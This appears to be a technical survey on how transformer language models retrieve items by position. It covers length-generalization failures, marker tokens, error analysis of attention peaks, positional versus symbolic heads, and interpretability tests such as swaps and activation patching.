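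Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, argued that the missing ability is reading a value from a given position. They fine-tuned three pretrained language models, with 350 to 560 million parameters, to go through a string of bits and state after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Each step needs only the current bit and the previous answer. The models trained on strings of 10 to 20 bits and failed on longer ones. When the researchers kept the calculation the same but put each bit directly before its answer, so that the model no longer had to find it, a model solved strings of up to 60 bits perfectly.

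Maps of how strongly each input token influenced each output also showed the failure. A correct solution produces two diagonal lines, one for the current bit and one for the previous answer. The model had trained on strings of up to 20 bits, and on a 40-bit string the line for the current bit broke up right after the 20th output.

The researchers fixed this by adding marker tokens. They put a randomly chosen word before each bit and repeated the same words, in the same order, before the answers. In the running example, 7, 2, 9, 4 could become "oak 7 tin 2 fog 9 jam 4". To find the third value, the model searches for "fog" and reads what follows, so it looks up the value by content instead of position. With markers, the models again solved strings of up to 60 bits, whether the researchers supplied the markers in the answer or the models had to write them. A marker before every third bit worked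 almost as well.

In control experiments, markers failed when they were all the same, when those in the answer did not match those in the input, and when ten color names repeated in a cycle, so that a search had several matches. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on also failed, since the training inputs had at most 20 bits and 21 never appeared as a marker. Markers did not help models that started from random weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that models learn to read the token next to a marker during pretraining on ordinary text.

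Markers also helped with addition. When digits of the same place value shared a marker, a model trained on numbers of 5 to 10 digits could add longer ones, in tests of up to 14 digits. Ebrahimi and colleagues present the markers as a way to locate the problem rather than a practical fix. Markers don't provide `array[index]`, because a program given only the number 3 must still determine which word marks the third value.

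### Small errors that grow with the index

Work from 2026 has made these failures easier to predict. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) trained the quadratic lookup with its original encoding, $j$ and $j^2$, which does not depend on the training length. They fixed the form of the construction and learned its numerical parameters by gradient descent. They trained on strings of 1 to 51 bits and tested on strings of up to 511 bits. Accuracy at 511 bits averaged 60% over 20 runs. A single pair of sine and cosine coordinates did no better than chance.

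Zhu and Chiang trace the failure to small errors in the learned weights, which move the peak of the scores away from the target. A general blurring of the attention weights is unlikely to be the main cause, because these models multiplied their scores by $\ln n$ to keep attention sharp on long inputs.

The exact construction scores position $j$ at $2qj - j^2$, where $q$ is the index. Suppose training arrives at 2.01 instead of 2. The score is then

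$$2.01\,qj - j^2,$$

which peaks at $j = 1.005\,q$. For index 51, the largest in training, the peak is at 51.26, and position 51 still has the highest score. At index 100 the peak is at 100.5, and positions 100 and 101 tie. At index 400 the layer reads position 402. The training examples contain no sign of the problem, because up to index 51 every answer is right.

Another error grows even faster with the index. In the exact construction, the part of the query that multiplies $j^2$ is constant. If it varies slightly with the index $q$, the score gains a term $\chi q j^2$, where $\chi$ is the strength of that dependence, and the peak moves by roughly $\chi q^2$. With $\chi = 0.0001$, the layer reads correctly up to index 70 and then starts to read the next position. At index 400 it is off by 17 positions.

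For a lookup to work up to length $n$, the tolerance for errors of the first type must shrink as $1/n$ and the tolerance for the leak as $1/n^2$. Zhu and Chiang prove that, if the weights lie in a fixed range, the fraction of weight settings that solve every input of length $n$ therefore falls as $1/n^3$. This fraction shrinks about a thousandfold between 51 and 511 bits. If the task is always to read position 1, the fraction does not shrink, and models trained on that task were still perfectly accurate at 511 bits.

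The analysis suggested a repair. Zhu and Chiang took the part of the query that depends on the index and, where it multiplies $j^2$, passed it through the function

$$F(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{1+\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}},$$

whose output is always shorter than 1. The leak can then no longer grow with the index, and the fraction of working settings falls only as $1/n$. With the same training, accuracy at 511 bits rose from 60% to 85%. The error in the example with 2.01 remains, which fits the fact that the repaired models were still far from perfect.

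Measurements on trained models support this explanation. Among 100 models trained without the repair, those with smaller errors of either type tended to be more accurate at unseen lengths, with rank correlations of −0.66 for the leak and −0.52 for the other error. But gradient descent does not pick weights at random from a fixed range, so the fraction of working settings can be used to rank tasks by difficulty but not to predict a particular accuracy. The models also have only one layer and no layer normalization, and a deeper network might correct some of these errors.

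*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives a more general result, estimating how long the training inputs must be for a transformer to also handle longer ones. It argues that the transformer succeeds once every longer input has a short training input that leads to nearly the same computation. The required length increases with the size of the parameters. This is a problem for index lookup, because sharp attention on a single position needs large parameters or large encodings. How different positional encodings change the estimate is still an open question.

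### How positional and symbolic heads develop

The length at which a lookup fails also depends on whether it searches by position or by content. Urrutia and colleagues trained the same 12-layer transformer, with one head per layer and rotary encodings, on two tasks with the same structure. In the number task, each number gives the number of positions to count back, and the path ends at a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair of letters, and the second letter matches the first letter of the next pair to visit. Inputs had 17 tokens and required one to four steps.

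The researchers measured how each head's attention changed when two tokens swapped places. At the start of training, attention was almost uniform, so swapping tokens made almost no difference and heads scored high as both positional and symbolic. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic.

In the number task, the model learned one-step questions first, then two-step, three-step and four-step questions. This order tracked the appearance of positional heads, since each extra step needs another one. Symbolic heads in the later layers kept the retrieved letter in place until the output. In the letter task, the model used only symbolic heads and learned all four types of question at almost the same time, when the head in the last layer formed.

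Rotary encodings rotate queries and keys in many planes, each at its own speed. To look back $m$ steps, the network can give every position the same key before rotation and turn the query back by $m$ steps. In a plane that rotates by $\theta$ radians per position, the token at distance $d$ then scores $\cos((d-m)\,\theta)$.

A slow plane barely distinguishes neighbors. At 0.005 radians per position, their scores differ by about 0.00001. The early layers of the number model relied on fast planes, with typical speeds of 0.87 to 1 radian per position. At 0.87, a direct neighbor of the target scores 0.35 less than the target, but a token seven positions away has turned almost a full circle and scores only 0.02 less. At 29 positions the difference is 0.0002, but training inputs had 17 tokens and never contained a token that far from the target. Choosing a different speed does not solve the problem,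 because the single-plane limit of about $2\pi^2/n^2$ on the gap still applies.

In a search by letter, the angle between query and key should depend on the letters, and rotation by position only disturbs it. In all but the first layer, the letter model mostly used slow planes, which rotate by roughly 0.003 to 0.012 radians per position.

Urrutia and colleagues then lengthened the inputs by adding tokens at the beginning, where the model never had to look, while keeping the number of steps to count back within the range seen in training. Accuracy on the number task still collapsed almost immediately, while the letter model stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens. The theory predicted this difference but not the exact breaking point. In the paper's hand-built version of the letter lookup, which uses a single plane, the guaranteed separation between letters vanishes at about 290 tokens. The trained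 model evidently uses a more robust method, possibly one that combines several planes.

Large language models gave a similar result on one-step versions of the tasks when they had to answer in a single token with reasoning switched off. GPT 5.4's accuracy on the number task fell from 98% with 12 tokens to search to 45% with 32 and 8% with 100. On the letter task, it scored 96%, 99% and 85% at the same lengths. GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 also lost accuracy much faster on the number task. These scores show that counting back is harder, but they don't identify which heads are responsible.

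### Diagnosing a failed lookup

The output alone rarely shows why a lookup fails, so it helps to record how much attention weight the target gets and which position gets the most, for every index and several input lengths. Varying the index and the length separately helps narrow down the cause. If small indices fail as soon as the input gets longer, either the added positions compete for attention or the token doing the lookup has changed position. If only large indices fail, the attention peak has probably drifted off the target, or the positions they name never occurred in training.

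| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred weights: the target has the highest weight, but the output is close to an average | The score gap is too small for the number of positions | Multiply the scores by a factor that grows with $\ln n$; use an encoding with a constant gap; store values as separate bits and round them |
| Off-by-one reads: the highest weight is beside the target, and further away at larger indices | Small errors in the weights, or rounding | Repeat the test in 32-bit arithmetic; limit the part of the query that multiplies $j^2$; train on larger indices |
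| Collapse beyond the training length: the peak is in an unrelated place | Unfamiliar encodings, or rotations that have come full circle | Train on many lengths; don't scale positions to one training length; draw positions at random from a larger range; add markers |
| Poor accuracy even at the training length | The index and the positions have different forms, or the architecture does not suit the input order | Encode both in the same way; put the index after the data; add a layer if the index comes first |

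If an off-by-one read disappears in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding caused it. Training cannot remove a tie caused by rounding, such as the one between positions 16 and 17 in bfloat16. If the error remains in 32-bit arithmetic and grows with the index, the weights are the more likely cause.

Of these remedies, the limited query has the most direct support, because Zhu and Chiang tested it on index lookup itself. The evidence for random positions and markers comes from other tasks, and random positions require an index that uses the same numbering. Binary position codes should prevent the gradual drift, because the layer compares each bit separately, but none of these experiments trained a lookup with them. With these codes, a model trained on 64 positions has never seen the seventh bit change, so it may ignore that bit and confuse position 65 with position 1.

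It is best to check where attention peaks before sharpening it. If the peak has moved to the next position, a larger multiplier puts almost all the weight on the wrong value and removes the blurred average that might have revealed the problem.

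## Checking whether a trained language model looks up by position

A correct answer from a trained language model does not show how the model found it. Four tests can narrow down the method: asking for the k-th item of a list, moving the items or their positions, reading the attention weights, and changing the internal state that selects the item. For the list "red, blue, red, green", the correct answer to "What is the third item?" is red.

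### Asking for the k-th item

The question contains a number but no color, and red occurs twice, so the model cannot find the target by searching for a particular word. A single right answer is weak evidence of lookup by position, because a model that always outputs the first or the most common item would also output red. The test therefore needs to cover every value of k and many lists, and to compare the model's accuracy with guessing.

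The third item is rarely the third token. If each comma is its own token, the third token of the list is "blue" and the third item is the fifth token. Instructions before the list and words that span several tokens shift the item further. The model has to identify which token the number refers to before it can read from that token.

A model can also avoid the lookup by numbering the items in its output. Once it has written "1 red, 2 blue, 3 red", it can find the third item by matching the 3, which is a lookup by content. A model that runs code can do the lookup in Python. The test should therefore require an immediate answer without reasoning or tools, but some models don't comply. Urrutia and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 out of their 2026 tests of counting back because these models wrote out their reasoning on longer lists, although the prompt asked for the answer alone. Even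 an immediate answer is computed through many layers, so success shows that a model can retrieve by position but not that it does so in one layer.

In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words, with reasoning switched off in the main tests. As a control, they asked how many items a list contained. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B counted perfectly, but in 20-letter lists it found the k-th letter from the start 83.9% of the time and the k-th letter from the end only 16.1% of the time.

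| Test (all scores from May 2026) | Model | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-th of 20 letters, from the start | Qwen3.5, 2B and 9B | 22.9% and 83.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| k-th of 20 letters, from the end | Qwen3.5, 2B and 9B | 5.8% and 16.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Second-to-last of four letters | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Counting back, 12 and 100 tokens | GPT 5.5 | 55% and 7% | Urrutia and colleagues |
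| Counting back, 12 and 100 tokens | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% and 6% | Urrutia and colleagues |
| Matching a letter, 12 and 100 tokens | GPT 5.5 | 87% and 66% | Urrutia and colleagues |
| Matching a letter, 12 and 100 tokens | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 92% and 86% | Urrutia and colleagues |

Larger Gemma and GPT models were nearly perfect when counting from the start, but counting from the end remained harder across model families. The counting task in the table always counts from the end, so its low scores reflect that added difficulty as well as the difficulty of finding a position. They probably understate how well the same models would do on `array[k]`.

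Results on Python expressions were similar. Qwen3.5-4B evaluated `xs[k]` correctly 93% of the time, `xs[-k]` 17% of the time, and `xs[xs[k]]`, which chains two lookups, 6% of the time. Light fine-tuning on about 70,000 position questions raised these scores to 99%, 71% and 44%. Reasoning can also help, at least in larger models. It raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average on four position tasks from 63% to 94%, so a test that permits reasoning can substantially overstate how accurately a model retrieves directly.

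Zhang and colleagues speculate that a model numbers the items as it reads them. The third item is then already labeled 3, but to find the second-to-last item, the model must subtract from the length of the list. They add that rotary encodings keep positions out of the vectors passed between layers, which would make the subtraction hard. The encodings cannot be the whole reason, because a causally masked head can compute a position by averaging.

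The newest models in these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, came out in April 2026. Neither paper has scores for later ones.

### Moving the items and moving the positions

Swapping the third and fourth items of the example gives "red, blue, green, red". A model that looks up the third item outputs green, while one that output red because red came first still outputs red. The reverse test keeps the items in order but inserts a remark between blue and the second red. The third item is still red, but its token comes later in the text. If the output changes, the model relied on the token's position in the text rather than the item's position in the list.

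Both changes show what the answer depends on, but not how the model computes it. A model that numbers the items as it reads and then searches for the label 3 would pass both tests, although its last step is a content lookup.

Copying a string is a related test that requires many reads. To write the j-th token, a model can read position j, or it can find the token it has just written in the string and take the one that follows. Repeated tokens distinguish the two methods. If the string begins "red, blue, red, green" and the model has copied the first three tokens, a content search for red finds two successors, blue and green.

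In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They put spaces between letters and digits so that every character was one token. Forward copying stayed nearly perfect up to 50 tokens, even when tokens repeated. This does not prove that the models look up by position, because they could find their place among repeated tokens by matching several preceding tokens instead of one.

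Longer texts were more revealing. When the models copied paragraphs of randomized placeholder Latin, each about 500 tokens long, their errors began almost exclusively at ambiguous tokens, which have different successors in different places. Ambiguity should not affect a model that simply reads position j. This evidence would be weak if most tokens were ambiguous, however, because most errors would then start at one by chance.

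The same models also had to find a given token and report its neighbor. In every matched comparison, they did better with the neighbor on the right than with the one on the left. They did poorly with both when the token occurred more than once. Induction heads, which read the token after a match, account for the difference between the two sides. Removing them ruined the models' ability to report the neighbor on the right of a unique token but hardly affected their ability to report the neighbor on the left. Removing the heads that read the token before a match had the opposite effect.

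Fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters largely eliminated the preference. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, the model copied unique tokens perfectly in both directions on strings of 101 to 200 tokens. Its accuracy fell on strings with repeated tokens. A general lookup by position would have handled those too, so neither pretraining nor fine-tuning seems to have produced one.

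Training data can influence whether a model learns to copy by matching context or by computing the target position. In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024), small models trained on text with few repeated phrases appeared to favor matching context. Models also did poorly on text with more or less repetition than their training data.

### Reading the attention weights

Attention weights show where a head reads. If we swap red and green in the example, a positional head's weights stay in place, while a symbolic head's weights move with the words.

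Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turn this into a definition. For the token that does the reading, let $s_{kj}$ be the attention score that the $k$-th token would get if it stood at position $j$. The scores in the actual text are $s_{11}, s_{22}, \dots, s_{mm}$, where $m$ is the number of earlier tokens. On this input the head is

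$$\text{positional if } s_{kj} = s_{jj}, \qquad \text{symbolic if } s_{jk} = s_{jj}, \qquad \text{for all } j, k \le m.$$

Put the scores in a grid with one row per token and one column per position. For a positional head all rows are the same, and for a symbolic head all columns are the same. If both hold, every entry is equal and the head spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. The paper's exclusion theorem extends this to heads that only come close to either definition:

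$$\mathrm{Var}(s_{11},\dots,s_{mm}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k}(s_{kj}-s_{jj})^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k}(s_{jk}-s_{jj})^2$$

The first sum is 0 for a positional head and the second is 0 for a symbolic one. If both are small, the actual scores can hardly vary. The proof gets from $s_{jj}$ to $s_{kk}$ by changing first the token and then the position, so if both changes in score are small, the two scores are close. If a head gives the third of four positions a score of 1 and the others 0, the variance is 3/16, the first sum contributes 0 and the second contributes 6/16.

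The theorem applies to one input at a time. A head may be positional on one prompt and symbolic on another, or mix the two on the same prompt. Finding the last occurrence of a word requires a mixture, which the paper constructs using one head with two rotary angles. One angle is zero, so that part of the score depends only on the word. The other angle is small, and its part of the score favors later positions.

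The paper's index task is the lookup with a single index at the end. A one-layer model with a symbolic head cannot solve it, because rearranging the list changes the correct answer but not the model's output. A positional head with a single rotary angle $\theta$ can solve it. As in counting back, the index $j$ sets how far the query turns, and position $i$ gets the score $\cos(\theta(j-i))$.

To see which angles work in training, the researchers trained one-layer models with one head and one fixed angle on lists of 32 tokens. The total rotation across the list ranged from zero to one full turn. The index task needed the larger angles, while lookup by symbol needed small ones. When the angle was too small for the index task, accuracy fell most in the middle of the list, because a target there has positions with similar scores on both sides. If 32 positions are spread over half a turn and the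 scores equal the cosines, a target at either end gets about 6.5% of the attention weight and one in the middle gets 4.3%.

Urrutia and colleagues then measured the attention heads of five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The prompt listed 256 people with their favorite colors and asked about one of them. They swapped pairs of entries and used cosine similarity to compare the attention weights at the two places before and after each swap. For example, if the weights are 0.6 and 0.1 and stay in place, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.32. If the weights move with the entries, the scores are reversed.

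In Gemma 2 2B, early layers had high positional scores and later layers were more symbolic. Within the heads, slow rotations were associated with symbolic behavior and moderately fast ones with positional behavior. The fastest rotations often scored high on both because they spread attention almost evenly, as the theorem requires. Symbolic behavior dominated when the question was about the first entry, and behavior became more positional as the target moved down the list.

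A head can score high on both measures without attending evenly. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.3 that stay in place give scores of 1 and 0.8. A high attention weight also doesn't prove that the answer depends on the head, because later layers may not use what it retrieves. And because the prompt identified a person by name, a positional head found this way may not help find the k-th item.

### Changing the internal query

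An intervention can test whether the answer follows the model's internal query. The experimenter runs the model on "cat, dog, owl, fox" with the question "What is the fourth item?" and saves the vector at the last token after one of the middle layers. The experimenter then inserts that vector at the same point in the run on the color list, where the question asks for the third item. The answer changes from red to green if the vector carries the index 4, or to fox if it already carries the retrieved word. Later heads all compute their queries from this vector, so the test shows what information selects the answer, but not which head uses it.

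Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, carried out a similar transfer with questions about linked pairs. The first text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. Inserting the vector from the second run into the first can have four results:

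| What the vector carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The place of the pair in the list, here second (positional) | jam |
| The name in the question, Ann (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word, pie (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing that selects a pair | tea |

The model could also have answered "pie" because the vector already contained the retrieved word. To rule this out, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which does not occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they transferred the vector just before retrieval, but it did when they transferred it one layer later. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer rather than the word itself, and that pointer had no target in the first text.

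The main experiment covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items instead of two, the positional mechanism controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior, and many of the other answers came from groups near the right one. This spread resembles the bell-shaped weights of a lookup whose score gap is too small.

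In the middle of the list, the name or the pointer often determined the model's answer. Which one did so depended on word order, because of the causal mask. The token "tea" comes after "Tim" and can store the name, so the model can find "tea" by content when asked "What does Tim love?" "Tim" cannot store "tea", so the model relies more on the pointer when asked "Who loves tea?"

For Gemma 2 2B, a formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the distribution of answers with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only an exact position reached 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except at the first group.

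In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (October 2026), Zhou isolated the positional part of the vector. Zhou used lists of four facts, such as who eats which food, and measured how the vector changes when the question moves from the first person to the second. Zhou then averaged this change over many lists and added the average to the vector for new lists with other names and foods. If the model uses the order of the facts as an address, it should now answer a question about the first person with the second person's food.

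Over all twelve moves between the four places, the answer followed the move in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma 3 4B and 36.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random changes of the same size worked in at most 0.01% of cases. Inserting the model's own vector for the other question worked in 92 to 97% of cases, so a general failure of such interventions does not explain the weaker results for Gemma and Llama. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the success rates for the moves fell to 44.5% for Qwen, 42.4% for Gemma and 14.0% for Llama.

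The address is a fact's position among the facts, rather than a position among names or tokens. If Alice and Bob share an apple in the first sentence and Carol eats a pear in the next, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each model, the question's vector was closer to the typical vector for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place in at least 96% of such cases. When filler made order and token distance point to different facts, Qwen followed order more often than distance, by 72 percentage points. The other two models also followed order more often, but by a smaller margin.

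In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses of later facts were closer together, and the added vector reached the first fact most reliably. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the positional mechanism is weak in the middle of longer lists.

In both experiments, the model was given a name and converted it into a place in the list. The results support the second half of an index lookup, in which an internal address selects what to read. The transfer between the animal and color lists tests whether the words "the third item" produce the same address.
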